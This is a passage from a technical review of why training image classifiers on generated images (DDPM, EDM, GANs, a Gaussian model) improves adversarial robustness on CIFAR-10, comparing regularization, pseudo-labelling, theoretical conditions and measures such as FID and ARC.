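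None of the regularizers in the table adds much more than three points, while the two sets of generated images add 6.3 and 9.0. The networks and training settings differ, so small differences between rows mean little. But Wang and colleagues gained their 9.0 points over a baseline that already used weight averaging, weight decay and, judging by their description, label smoothing.

### CutMix and the case for regularization

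The best conventional augmentation method is CutMix, which replaces part of one training image with part of another. Rice and colleagues had found that augmentations of this kind did no better than early stopping, but Rebuffi and colleagues showed that they can when combined with weight averaging. CutMix alone reached about the same peak accuracy as the usual random crops, but accuracy stayed there instead of falling. This left many good checkpoints, and averaging their weights produced a network better than any of them. With CutMix and weight averaging, WRN-28-10 reached 57.50% and the larger WRN-70-16 reached 60.07%, about three points above its baseline.

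This supports the regularization view because it shows that results from early stopping understate the benefit of regularization. Early stopping saves the best checkpoint but ends useful training. A good regularizer lets training continue, so the network can improve beyond its earlier peak.

Generated images certainly allow longer training. Wang and colleagues trained WRN-28-10 with 20 million of them and an original share of 0.2, and robust accuracy at the last checkpoint kept rising:

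| Passes | No generated images, best | No generated images, last | 20 million images, best | 20 million images, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 54.57% | 44.89% | 63.69% | 63.84% |
| 800 | 53.13% | 44.58% | 65.66% | 65.63% |
| 1,200 | – | – | 66.31% | 66.60% |
| 1,600 | – | – | 67.14% | 67.10% |
| 2,000 | – | – | 67.22% | 67.17% |
| 2,400 | – | – | 67.31% | 67.30% |

In 2,400 passes, the network used each real image about 480 times and showed no sign of overfitting, although 400 uses had caused severe overfitting in the network trained without generated images. Repeating the real images is evidently harmless when they make up only a fifth of each batch.

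CutMix and generated images also seem to provide some of the same benefit. On WRN-28-10, CutMix added 3.1 points and a million DDPM images added 6.3, but the two together added only 6.3. On WRN-70-16, the combination reached 64.20%, compared with 63.58% for the images alone. Wang and colleagues tried five augmentations with a million EDM images: CutMix, Cutout (which blanks out a patch), AutoAugment, RandAugment and IDBH (which was designed for adversarial training). All five scored between 62.81% and 63.30%, slightly below the 63.35% from ordinary crops and flips. Label smoothing still helped, but only by half a point.

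Generated images probably already provide the regularization that these methods provide, which would account for up to about three percentage points of their gain over the early-stopped baseline. This does not show that they provide nothing else. When Rebuffi and colleagues ran the same test with 500,000 photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images, CutMix lowered WRN-28-10's robust accuracy from 63.05% to 62.06%. CutMix was therefore redundant with those photographs too, even though they contain new information about the world.

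Two further results show that preventing overfitting and raising peak accuracy can occur separately. When Rebuffi and colleagues used MixUp, which blends pairs of training images, without weight averaging, it prevented the late fall in accuracy, but accuracy levelled off below the baseline's peak. Adding a million images from BigGAN or VDVAE, two other generators, didn't prevent the fall, but with weight averaging and the best share of original images, it raised the best checkpoint's accuracy by 1.55 and 1.07 points respectively.

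Huang and colleagues lean more toward a regularization-like account. They measured how many principal components, the main directions of variation in a network's features, a WRN-28-10 needs to keep 99% of its clean accuracy. The number was 14 without generated images and 11 with them. They suggest that image quality may not be the most important factor. But feature alignment raised the number from 14 to 42 and also improved robust accuracy, so a simpler set of features can't be the main cause of robustness either.

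### Training without the real images

Varying the share of real images in the training data is a more direct test. If generated images only regularize the classifier while it learns from real ones, a classifier trained on generated images alone should learn nothing useful.

Gowal and colleagues varied the share of real images in training from 100% to zero, using a million images from each of four generators. At the best share for each generator, WRN-28-10 gained 6.3 points from DDPM images, 3.73 from StyleGAN2 images, and the small amounts given above from BigGAN and VDVAE images. The best share differed between generators. A larger share of real images keeps training closer to the true distribution but leaves less room for images outside the training set.

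A network trained only on DDPM images scored 58.43%, four points better than the 54.44% from the 50,000 real images, although every DDPM image derives from them. Adding the real images back at the best share raised the score by about two more points, to 60.73%, presumably because they correct errors in DDPM's copy of the distribution. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern with EDM. One million EDM images alone beat the real training set, and the best share of real images was 0.3. With five million EDM images, a share of 0.2 was slightly better than 0.3 in all three settings they tried.

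The classifier therefore learned most of what it needed from the generated images themselves. The BigGAN result is evidence that the benefit does not come only from a million images being harder to memorize than 50,000. Trained on BigGAN images alone, the same network had a robust accuracy of 43.34% on the real test set, eleven points below the baseline. Its robust accuracy on new BigGAN images was 51.61 points higher, or about 95%, so it had learned to classify BigGAN images robustly rather than just memorizing its training images, but this did not carry over to photographs. For the DDPM network, the gap between new generated images and the real test set was 5.74 points.

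Both networks were trained on a million images, none of them real, yet they differed by 15 points. The number of images can't explain that difference, so the distribution they come from must matter. Very unrealistic images can still help a little. Gowal and colleagues gained almost a point by mixing in blurry samples from a simple Gaussian model.

### Why the gains level off

In the 400-pass experiment, most of the improvement comes from the first 500,000 generated images. Another 49.5 million add less than two points, partly because the run draws only 14 million generated images and can't use all 50 million. The largest sets were therefore bound to give nearly the same result. But sets of five or ten million, which the run could have used, also added little.

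Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the limited capacity of WRN-28-10. As the generated set grows, accuracy on the training images falls while accuracy on the test images rises, so the network can no longer fit all the training images. It also needs longer training. Going from 400 to 2,400 passes with 20 million images added about 3.5 points, more than any increase in the number of images beyond 500,000 did at a fixed training length.

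Gowal and colleagues' ImageNet runs fit the capacity explanation, though the differences are small. After 200 passes, the generated images added 0.9 points for ResNet-152 but left the smaller ResNet-50 almost unchanged (42.57% and 42.75%). After 100 passes, the gain for ResNet-152 was larger, at 2.3 points. If the images helped mainly by preventing memorization, longer training should have increased the benefit.

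Bartoldson and colleagues removed repetition almost entirely. They trained eight sizes of WideResNet, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on between 5 million and 100 million generated images, and with rare exceptions they used each image once. They then fitted the test loss with a formula of the kind used for language models:

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the runs ($B$ and $E$ depend on image quality). The loss falls as either $N$ or $D$ grows, and no increase in one can remove the part due to the other. This is the plateau that Wang and colleagues found in a network of fixed size.

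A network that sees each image once has little opportunity to memorize, so preventing memorization can't be why the larger sets helped in these runs. But more images also meant more training steps, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. With images from one of the better generators, the best use of a computing budget $C$ was to increase parameters as $C^{0.56}$ and images as $C^{0.43}$. With ten times the compute, it would therefore be best to train a network 3.6 times as large on 2.7 times as many images.

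Extra training compute improves robustness much less without the generated images. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) fitted a power law relating robust accuracy to training compute. The exponent was only 0.01, so ten times the compute multiplies robust accuracy by about 1.02. The trend was considerably better for models trained with extra data, even synthetic data.

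### Pseudo-labels as distillation

The recipe could also act as a regularizer through distillation, in which one network learns to reproduce the outputs of another. This often makes predictions smoother and less overconfident. Since the pseudo-labels come from an ordinary classifier, the robust classifier might benefit more from what the ordinary one learned than from the images.

The classifier that labels the generated images is unlikely to be the source of the robustness gain. It is an ordinary classifier with no robustness of its own, and it gives each image a single class rather than a full set of probabilities, so its labels are as overconfident as the original ones. When Gowal and colleagues used a much worse labelling classifier, with 74.47% clean accuracy, WRN-28-10 still reached 58.15% robust accuracy, nearly four points above the baseline.

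Wang and colleagues came closer to a direct test by comparing a million images from an unconditional EDM, which needed pseudo-labels, with a million from the version that takes the class as an input. Robust accuracy was 62.45% with pseudo-labels and 63.35% without them. An ordinary classifier helped select the images in both sets, but it was not used for the sets of five million or more, which gave slightly better results still.

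Experiments with distillation on the real images alone give a rough idea of how much distillation could contribute. It added 1.7 points in Dong, Liu and Shang's experiment and 2.7 in the version with weight averaging that Dong, Xu and colleagues tested, both on ResNet-18. ADR, a more recent self-distillation method, made almost no difference to WRN-34-10 in Huang and colleagues' comparison (55.26% against 55.27%). In the runs with five million or more class-conditional images, the generator was the only other network that could influence the classifier, and only through the images and their classes.

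## Deliberately poor images and imperfect labels

Gowal and colleagues tested how good generated images and their labels have to be to improve robustness by deliberately making them worse. They trained on images from a very crude generator, then on good images with many wrong labels. They also worked out conditions under which training on generated images would lose nothing.

### A Gaussian generator

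Their hypothesis was that extra images help if they are varied and don't duplicate the training set. Ordinary augmentation produces images that stay close to the originals. Samples from a Gaussian distribution are extremely blurry, but every one is different. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take the 5,000 training images of one class. Each is a list of 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels in three colours). Find their first 200 principal components, the patterns along which these images vary most.
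2. Describe each image by its 200 coordinates along those patterns, and fit one multivariate Gaussian to the coordinates.
3. Draw random points from the Gaussian, convert them back into pixels, and clip any value outside the permitted range. Continue until there are 100,000 images of the class.
4. Do the same for the other nine classes, then train WRN-28-10 adversarially on a mixture of real images and this million.

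Principal components are uncorrelated, so before clipping each sample has a simple form:

$$x = m_y + \sum_{j=1}^{200} \sqrt{\lambda_{y,j}}\; z_j\, v_{y,j}$$

Here $m_y$ is the average image of class $y$, $v_{y,j}$ is the $j$-th pattern, $\lambda_{y,j}$ is the variance of the training images along it, and the $z_j$ are independent standard normal draws. A generated frog image is the average frog image plus a random mixture of 200 fixed patterns. The samples have an FID of 117.62, compared with about 3 for DDPM. The ordinary classifier that labelled the DDPM images also labelled these.

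The best original share was 80%, which raised robust accuracy from 54.44% to 55.37%, a gain of 0.93 points. Every share between 50% and 90% improved robust accuracy, while lower shares reduced it. For comparison, Rebuffi and colleagues gained 0.91 points on the same network with MixUp.

### How firm the gain is

The ten baseline runs had a standard deviation of 0.39 points, so the gain is about 2.4 standard deviations. By a rough calculation, one more baseline run would score 55.37% or higher about one time in forty. But the 80% share was the best of several tested. If there were five between 50% and 90%, and the Gaussian images had no effect, the best of the five would score this high about one time in eight, but all five would beat the baseline only about one time in thirty.

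Differences in training may also have contributed to the gains. Rebuffi and colleagues, who first reported the experiment, trained their baseline for 400 passes and cut the learning rate in one step. With generated images, they trained for 800 passes, lowered the learning rate smoothly, and used larger batches. Gowal and colleagues describe a single 400-pass recipe but report the same accuracies to the second decimal. These differences could explain part of a one-point gain, though they matter little for a gain of six points.

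The two papers also disagree about whether the Gaussian images were filtered. Gowal and colleagues say they were not. Rebuffi and colleagues say they drew five million images from each generator and kept the 100,000 per class that an ordinary classifier scored highest. They report an FID of 120.63 for the Gaussian itself and 117.62 for the filtered set. The later paper, by Gowal and colleagues, also reports 117.62, so its images may have been filtered. If so, they were chosen using information from the classifier and were not quite as crude as they seem.

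*Doing More with Less* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021), a workshop version of the paper, called gains of 1.07 points from VDVAE and 1.55 from BigGAN "smaller (although significant)". The final paper describes only the gains from StyleGAN2 and DDPM as significant. By that standard, the 0.93-point gain from the Gaussian images isn't significant either. These images probably do help a little, but the true gain could easily be half a point.

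Even at face value, this gain is about a seventh of the 6.29 points that the same number of DDPM images added, which counts against the idea that any large set of extra images would work as well. However, the comparison is not a clean test of regularization. With an original share of 80%, the network uses each real image about 320 times in 400 passes, compared with 120 times at a share of 30%. The blurry images also look nothing like photographs, so the network could learn to handle them separately and still memorize the real ones.

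The poor images may help because they show the broad colours and layout of each class. Real images vary a great deal along these patterns, so a change of 8/255 per pixel is small by comparison. Fine texture varies less, so an attack can overwhelm it more easily. Training on images with almost no texture might push the network to rely more on colour and layout, though nobody tested this in these experiments.

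### Four conditions for losing nothing

Gowal and colleagues also offered a theoretical explanation. Let $P$ be the true distribution of images and $Q$ the distribution of generated ones. Let $\mathcal{X}$ be the set of realistic images, meaning those that $P$ can produce, with $y^*(x)$ the correct label of $x$ and $\hat y(x)$ its pseudo-label. They assume that no realistic image lies within the perturbation budget of another with a different label. Their four conditions are:

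- Accurate labeller: the ordinary classifier is right about every realistic image, so $\hat y(x) = y^*(x)$ for all $x \in \mathcal{X}$.
- Matching distribution: the generator produces every kind of realistic image exactly as often as it occurs, so $Q(W) = P(W)$ for every measurable $W \subseteq \mathcal{X}$.
- No adversarial samples: the generator never produces an altered realistic image that changes the labeller's answer. In symbols, $Q(W) = 0$ for $W = \{x+\delta : x \in \mathcal{X},\ \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon,\ \hat y(x+\delta) \ne \hat y(x)\}$.
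- Coverage: every region of realistic images has some chance of appearing, so $Q(W) > 0$ for every non-empty open $W \subseteq \mathcal{X}$.

According to Proposition 1, training a limited-capacity classifier on generated images gives the same robustness as training it on the true distribution if the labeller is accurate and the generated images follow that distribution. The proof takes one line because the two training problems are then identical.

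A near match should be nearly as good. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021) makes this precise for any fixed classifier $h$, provided that the classes are equally common in both distributions. Let $\mathrm{Rob}(h, P)$ be the average distance from an image to the nearest point that $h$ gets wrong. Then

$$\big|\mathrm{Rob}(h, Q) - \mathrm{Rob}(h, P)\big| \;\le\; \mathrm{cwd}(P, Q)$$

The right-hand side is the conditional Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that images must move, within their own classes, to turn one distribution into the other. To prove the bound, we pair each real image with a generated image of the same class. The distance from the real image to its nearest error is at most the distance to its partner plus the distance from the partner to the partner's nearest error. Averaging over the pairs gives one direction of the bound, and swapping $P$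 and $Q$ gives the other.

This is a good reason to expect better generators to produce more robust classifiers. It can't explain the Gaussian result, because blurry images are so far from photographs that the bound allows almost any difference in robustness.

Proposition 2 is meant to explain it. If the classifier has unlimited capacity, the generated distribution no longer needs to match the real one. It is enough that the labeller is accurate and that the generator covers the real distribution and produces no adversarial samples. Suppose a generator produces a thousand coloured blurs for every realistic frog. An unlimited network can learn whatever labels the blurs have without getting worse at classifying frogs. The blurs cause harm only if one lies very close to a realistic image and has a different label. Since every kind of realistic image eventually appears, the network has to learn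 to classify them all robustly.

The conditions are slightly too weak for the proof. Suppose a realistic frog and a generated blur labelled "truck" differ by $1.5\varepsilon$. The conditions allow this because the blur is outside the frog's perturbation budget of $\varepsilon$. But an attacker can move either image to the point halfway between them, and no classifier can label that point both "frog" and "truck". Requiring every realistic image to be more than $2\varepsilon$ from any realistic or generated image with a different label fixes the proof.

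A real network is somewhere between these two cases. Its capacity is limited, so learning blurs uses capacity that it needs for photographs. This is consistent with the loss of robustness when Gaussian images made up more than half of each batch. Real images help because they keep training closer to the true distribution and have correct labels.

### Worse labels

To test the first condition, Gowal and colleagues labelled a million DDPM images with seven ordinary classifiers whose accuracy on clean test images ranged from 36% to 96%. More accurate labellers produced more robust networks, but a rather poor labeller was still useful:

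| Network | No generated images | Labeller with 74.47% accuracy | Labeller with 95.68% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 54.44% | 58.15% | 60.73% |
| WRN-70-16 | 57.14% | 59.83% | 63.58% |

The weaker labeller mislabels about six times as many test images. If these runs used the same mixture of real and generated images as the main results, the extra mistakes lowered the score by 2.6 points on the smaller network and 3.8 on the larger one. The smaller network kept about 59% of its gain and the larger one about 42%. Larger networks may be better at learning the wrong labels along with the right ones, but two networks are too few to establish that.

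One likely reason for this tolerance is that robust accuracy depends mostly on easy images. A network can classify an image correctly under attack only if the image clearly belongs to its class, and even a labeller with 74% accuracy probably gets most of those images right. The labeller's mistakes should fall mainly on ambiguous images, many of which the robust network would misclassify under attack anyway.

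However, robust training can tolerate only so many wrong labels. *Revisiting Semi-supervised Adversarial Robustness via Noise-aware Online Robust Distillation* (2024) studied robust training when only a small part of the data has human labels. On CIFAR-100, as the share of wrong pseudo-labels rose from 30% to around 50%, clean accuracy fell by around 30% and robustness by around 20%. That setting is harsher than the CIFAR-10 recipe, which has 50,000 correctly labelled images.

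Gowal and colleagues didn't separately test the requirement that generated samples not be adversarial, since violating it has the same effect as mislabelling an image. They also consider the requirement unlikely to matter in practice. Even strong attacks without gradient access need thousands of queries to find an adversarial example, so a generator would rarely produce one by accident.

### BigGAN as the real world

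The other two conditions are hard to test on photographs, because nobody knows the true distribution of photographs. Gowal and colleagues therefore treated BigGAN's images as the true distribution. They trained networks on mixtures of BigGAN and Gaussian images and tested them on 10,000 new BigGAN images. This let them draw as many samples from the "true" distribution as they needed and control how far the training data departed from it.

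One experiment raised the share of BigGAN images in the training set from 0% to 100% in eight steps, with Gaussian images making up the rest. Robust accuracy rose with the share. When all the training images came from BigGAN, ResNet-18, WRN-28-10 and WRN-70-16 all came close to classifying every attacked image correctly, and the differences between them shrank. As Proposition 1 suggests, a small network does well if the training distribution is right.

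The coverage experiment kept the Gaussian share at 99% and used BigGAN images for the remaining 1%, increasing the number of classes they came from one at a time from zero to ten. A 400-pass run draws 20 million images, so even 1% amounts to about 200,000 BigGAN images. Accuracy rose with the number of classes, and much more for large networks. With all ten classes, WRN-70-16 scored 17.37 points higher than ResNet-18, compared with a gap of 6.5 points on CIFAR-10 without generated images.

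This is good evidence for the claim about capacity. When 99% of the training images are irrelevant to the test, a large network can fit them and still learn from the rest, while a small one has more trouble. The evidence about coverage is weaker. Each new class gives the network its first realistic examples of another tenth of the test set, so an improvement is unsurprising. A real generator is also more likely to miss unusual members of a class, such as a frog seen from below, than a whole class, and the experiment doesn't show how much missing those would reduce robustness.

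The BigGAN setting is also easy, possibly because its images lack diversity, as Gowal and colleagues suggest. More importantly, every BigGAN image in the training mixture is a fresh sample from the test distribution, so it is like a new photograph in the original puzzle. These experiments show the effect of adding irrelevant images to real information, but they leave open how a generator could help without any new information.

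### What the conditions leave unexplained

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Robustness improved in these experiments even though no labeller was perfect and no generator matched the true distribution.

The Gaussian generator doesn't satisfy the conditions that were supposed to explain its results. It fails coverage because its samples vary along only 200 patterns per class, so any photograph with detail that these patterns can't reproduce has zero probability. A Gaussian over all 3,072 pixel values would achieve coverage, but it would also occasionally produce adversarial samples, because it gives some probability to every region where the labeller makes a mistake. Rebuffi and colleagues originally required only that adversarial samples be unlikely, which is easier to satisfy. Their heading for the argument was "Randomness is Enough", which became "Randomness might be enough"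 in the later paper.

Coverage also means very little for a finite set of images. Under a Gaussian over all pixel values, a sharp picture of a frog has a non-zero probability, but a million samples would never include one. The same is true of uniform random noise. If the training data were noise, everything the robust classifier learned about frogs would have to come from the labeller, which the theory assumes is already right about every realistic image. For diffusion images, Wang and colleagues' runs without pseudo-labels rule out the labeller as the main source of the gain.

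The larger problem is that the propositions only state when training on generated images is as good as training on the true distribution, which nobody can do. The experiments compare training on generated images with training on 50,000 real images, which the propositions don't cover. The propositions are therefore more useful for explaining why poor images may do no harm than why they would help.

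A theory of the benefit has to deal with finite data. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) analyses a case with two classes in $d$ dimensions. A rough classifier trained on a few labelled examples labels a larger set from a shifted distribution, and the final classifier learns only from that larger set. If the shift moves the centre of each class by less than a fixed fraction, at most a quarter, of the distance between the classes, then on the order of $\varepsilon^2 \sqrt{d}\,\log d$ unlabelled examples bring the robust error down to 1% or less. Robust learning would need as many examples from the original distribution, apart from logarithmic factors. In some settings the shifted examples worked better than those from the original distribution.

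So extra data can have imperfect images and labels and still make a classifier much more robust. But Deng and colleagues' extra examples are new observations, such as the 500,000 pictures from a web search in their CIFAR-10 experiments. Samples from a generator don't add information in the same way. In the Gaussian model, as the number of samples grows, their average approaches $m_y$, the average of the 5,000 training images (apart from the effect of clipping). Even a million samples would only give a very precise estimate of $m_y$, without bringing $m_y$ any closer to the average of all frogs.

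## Comparisons of generators: which properties predict the gain

A million DDPM images raised WRN-28-10's robust accuracy by 6.3 points, four times as much as a million BigGAN images did. Adversarial training takes a lot of compute, so it would help to know which images are better before training on them. FID, the standard measure of image quality, works well for comparing images from one generator but much less well for comparing different generators.

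### Nearest neighbours and coverage

Gowal and colleagues measured whether the images from five generators complement the training set instead of duplicating it, and how much of the real distribution they cover. Two of the generators, BigGAN and StyleGAN2, are generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn by competing with a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. A third, VDVAE, learns to compress images into a code and reconstruct them. The other two are DDPM and the crude Gaussian generator.

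The measurements compare images by their Inception features, reduced to 100 principal components:

1. Take 10,000 training images, the 10,000 test images and 10,000 generated images.
2. For each generated image, find the most similar of the other 29,999 images. Note whether it is a training image, a test image or another generated image. These three shares measure complementarity.
3. For each generated image, find the most similar test image. Count how many different test images turn up, and divide by 10,000. This is the generator's coverage of the test set. Coverage of the training images works the same way.

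Images from a perfect generator would have their nearest neighbour in each of the three sets about equally often. The generator's coverage would still be well below 100%, because some images are the nearest neighbour of several others. Even the real training images cover only 52.27% of the test set.

| Generator | Neighbour in training set | Neighbour in test set | Neighbour generated | Test coverage | FID | Robust accuracy |
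|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.13% | 0.22% | 99.65% | 12.24% | 117.62 | 55.37% |
| VDVAE | 11.97% | 12.14% | 75.89% | 33.76% | 26.44 | 55.51% |
| BigGAN | 14.97% | 14.81% | 70.22% | 39.06% | 13.78 | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2 | 28.13% | 27.22% | 44.65% | 48.29% | 2.57 | 58.17% |
| DDPM | 29.29% | 29.17% | 41.54% | 49.10% | 3.15 | 60.73% |

The neighbour shares and test coverage all rank the five generators in the same order as robust accuracy, while FID swaps StyleGAN2 and DDPM. A measure unrelated to robust accuracy would match this order only one time in 120. But these measures are closely related, so their agreement counts as one success, not four. They also predict the size of the gain poorly. BigGAN covers 5.3 points more of the test set than VDVAE but adds only half a point more robust accuracy, while DDPM covers only 0.8 points more than StyleGAN2 but adds 2.6 points more robust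 accuracy.

Complementarity predicts the gain less well when the comparison includes ordinary augmentation. CutMix images have their nearest neighbour in the training set 60% of the time and in the test set only 7%, so by this measure they should help less than BigGAN images. Yet Rebuffi and colleagues found that CutMix raised the same network's robust accuracy by 3.1 points, about twice as much as BigGAN.

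The BigGAN and VDVAE rows also describe filtered images. Gowal and colleagues drew five million images from each model and kept those that an ordinary classifier labelled most confidently. They apparently didn't filter the StyleGAN2 or DDPM images this way. Filtering improved VDVAE's FID from 36.88 to 26.44 but worsened BigGAN's from 11.07 to 13.78.

### Why StyleGAN2 falls short of its FID

StyleGAN2's images are closer to the training set than DDPM's by FID, but the classifier trained with them is 2.6 points less robust. Random variation between training runs is far too small to explain this.

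Gowal and colleagues suggest that StyleGAN2 has memorized some of its training images. FID can't detect copying, but the neighbour measures should, since copies would be closer to training images than to test images. But the evidence is weak. StyleGAN2's images are nearest to a training image 0.9 percentage points more often than to a test image, about what chance would produce in a sample of 10,000. The gap in coverage is more convincing, because StyleGAN2 covers 50.16% of the training images and 48.29% of the test images, while DDPM covers both about equally.

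The test isn't very sensitive either, because it uses only a fifth of the training set. By a rough calculation, if a generator only returned random training images, those images would have their nearest neighbour in the training sample about 42% of the time and in the test set about 22%. Gowal and colleagues repeated the measurement with features from a different network, and DDPM's images had their nearest neighbour in the training sample more often (31.20%) than in the test set (26.39%), a gap too large to be chance. They didn't report StyleGAN2 in that comparison, so it is hard to say which of the two generators memorizes more.

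At the best original share, StyleGAN2 images raised clean accuracy by 3.45 points, DDPM images by 2.05, BigGAN images by 1.27, and VDVAE images not at all. FID ranks the generators in the same order. FID compares images using features from Inception, an ordinary classifier, and attacks can easily change many of the features such classifiers use. A generator may therefore get a better FID for details that help an ordinary classifier but that a robust one can't rely on.

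A second comparison partly supports this. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* compares ten million images from each of two generators, using WRN-34-10. StyleGAN images raised clean accuracy from 84.9% to 86.0% but lowered robust accuracy from 53.1% to 52.5%. DDPM images raised them to 87.0% and 60.6%, so ranking the generators by FID did not give the correct order for clean accuracy here.

The advantage of diffusion models over GANs may be largely specific to CIFAR-10. On CelebA, a dataset of faces, the same paper found 63.4% robust accuracy with diffusion images and 63.1% with images from the GAN StyleFormer. On a 64-by-64-pixel version of ImageNet, robust accuracy was 28.4% with diffusion images and 28.2% with BigGAN images, neither much better than the 28.1% without generated images.

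### Changing only the sampling

Two generators differ in many ways besides FID. Wang and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment by keeping EDM fixed and changing the number of sampling steps. They trained WRN-28-10 on a million images from each setting, for both the class-conditional and the unconditional EDM. When there are too few steps, the sampler removes noise crudely and the images get worse.

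| Steps | FID, conditional | Robust accuracy, conditional | FID, unconditional | Robust accuracy, unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35.54 | 57.78% | 37.78 | 57.19% |
| 10 | 2.48 | 62.81% | 2.64 | 61.92% |
| 15 | 1.85 | 63.24% | 2.00 | 62.31% |
| 20 | 1.82 | 63.35% | 1.96 | 62.45% |
| 25 | 1.84 | 63.31% | 1.98 | 62.40% |
| 30 | 1.86 | 63.25% | 1.99 | 62.33% |
| 35 | 1.87 | 63.13% | 2.00 | 62.37% |
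| 40 | 1.88 | 63.03% | 2.01 | 62.24% |

Here FID is an excellent predictor. If we sort the conditional settings by FID, robust accuracy falls all the way down the list, except for one pair that differs by 0.01 points. Some of this must be luck, since repeated runs vary by about 0.12 points. But the drop between 10 steps and 5 is about five points, far more than the noise. (The exact figures for 5 steps are a little doubtful, because accuracy under AutoAttack is higher than under a plain PGD attack, and it should be lower.)

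The effect of FID is far from linear. Lowering FID from 35.54 to 2.48 added 5.0 points, or 0.15 per unit, while lowering it from 2.48 to 1.82 added 0.5 points, or 0.8 per unit. A logarithmic scale fits better, since each halving of $1 + \mathrm{FID}$ added between 1.5 and 1.8 points.

Even the 5-step images raised robust accuracy by 3.4 points over the early-stopped baseline. They did almost as well as Gowal and colleagues' StyleGAN2 images, whose FID is about fourteen times lower, and much better than their BigGAN images, whose FID is 13.78. The baselines in the two papers are nearly identical, so differences in training are unlikely to fully explain these results. The gain seems to depend on the kind of error that makes the FID worse. A diffusion model with too few steps probably still produces varied images with poor detail, whereas a GAN can produce sharp images that lack variety.

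Improving FID raised robustness less with an older diffusion model. Wang and colleagues kept that model's weights and replaced its sampling method with EDM's in two stages. FID improved from 10.06 to 4.03 and then to 2.98, and robust accuracy rose from 60.53% to 61.29% and then to 61.46%. Each halving of $1 + \mathrm{FID}$ added only about 0.6 points, less than half as much as in the step experiment. So even among diffusion models, the same improvement in FID can produce different gains in robustness. This makes it easier to understand why Huang and colleagues doubt that image quality is the most important factor.

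### Labels, which FID ignores

FID compares only images. If a generator produced perfect photographs but called every frog a truck, its FID would be the same.

Wang and colleagues' table shows that conditional images can give higher robust accuracy than unconditional ones despite a worse FID. Unconditional images generated in 20 steps have an FID of 1.96 and give 62.45% robust accuracy, while conditional images generated in 10 steps have an FID of 2.48 and give 62.81%. That difference alone could be noise, but at every number of steps the conditional images did better, by 0.6 to 0.9 points. The likely reason is that the unconditional images needed pseudo-labels, which came from a classifier with 96.15% test accuracy. The two sets of images may also differ in ways that FID doesn't measure, so labels might not account for the whole gap.

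The other datasets point in the same direction. Replacing DDPM with the conditional EDM changed both the images and the source of the labels:

| Dataset | Accuracy of the labeller used with DDPM | FID, DDPM | FID, EDM | Robust accuracy, DDPM | Robust accuracy, EDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 79.98% | 5.58 | 2.09 | 30.81% | 35.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.68% | 3.15 | 1.82 | 60.73% | 63.35% |
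| SVHN | 96.54% | 4.89 | 1.39 | 60.90% | 61.85% |

All of these runs used WRN-28-10 and a million images. FID improved by 3.5 on both CIFAR-100 and SVHN, but robust accuracy rose five times as much on CIFAR-100, where the pseudo-labels were worst. The datasets also differ in other ways, and better images may help less with SVHN's digits.

### Robust discriminators

*Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* offers ARC, a measure for comparing generators. The conditional Wasserstein distance between real and generated images limits how much robustness can differ between them, so a generator with a smaller distance is a safer choice, but the distance is hard to compute from samples.

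Discriminators offer a way around the problem. An ordinary discriminator is too good to be useful, since a ResNet-18 could tell generated images from real CIFAR-10 images at least 98% of the time for all seven generators in the study. ARC makes the task harder by letting an attacker alter every image, real or generated, within a budget $\varepsilon$. Let $R(\varepsilon)$ be the accuracy of the best possible discriminator under this attack. As the budget grows, $R$ falls toward 50%, which is no better than guessing. It falls quickly if the two distributions are close, because small changes are then enough to make them look alike. ARC is the area between the accuracy curve and the 50% line:

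$$\mathrm{ARC}(P,Q) = \int_0^\infty \Big( R(\varepsilon) - \tfrac12 \Big)\, d\varepsilon$$

To connect this area with the Wasserstein distance, pair each real image with a generated image of the same class, so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible. If the two images in a pair are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart, the attacker can move both to the point halfway between them, and the discriminator has to guess. It can do better than guessing only on pairs that are further apart, so

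$$R(\varepsilon) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \tfrac12 \Pr[\,d > 2\varepsilon\,]$$

where $d$ is the distance between the images in a pair. Integrating both sides over $\varepsilon$ turns the right side into a quarter of the average distance, which gives

$$4 \cdot \mathrm{ARC}(P,Q) \;\le\; \mathrm{cwd}(P,Q)$$

This inequality can't guarantee robustness, because a low ARC doesn't mean that the distance is small. A high ARC does mean that the distance is large, but a large distance can reduce robustness without having to. The two sides are equal in special cases, such as when the real and generated images of each class form two spheres with the same centre, but photographs don't have this structure. The evidence for ARC therefore comes from experiments.

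In the main experiment, the team adversarially trained one ResNet-18 per generator on a million generated images and no real ones, then measured its robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set. They computed ARC by training a separate ResNet-18 discriminator at each of several budgets. The last column of the table gives the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained non-adversarially on the same images.

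| Generator | Source of labels | FID | ARC | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | classifier | 3.17 | 0.06 | 53.1% | 94.8% |
| StyleGAN | generator | 2.92 | 0.32 | 45.0% | 91.2% |
| WGAN-ALP | classifier | 12.96 | 1.09 | 43.5% | 92.3% |
| E2GAN | classifier | 11.26 | 1.19 | 39.6% | 92.7% |
| DiffCrBigGAN | generator | 4.30 | 1.30 | 33.7% | 87.4% |
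| NDA | generator | 12.61 | 1.43 | 33.4% | 84.9% |
| DiffBigGAN | generator | 4.61 | 1.55 | 32.4% | 86.7% |

ARC ranks all seven generators in the right order. FID is off by 1.7 places on average, not much better than the 2.3 or so expected from a random order. DDPM is the only generator whose images gave better results than the 50,000 real ones (48.7%), and it has by far the lowest ARC. Computing FID with the features of a CIFAR-10 classifier instead of Inception doesn't help, because that ranks DDPM fourth.

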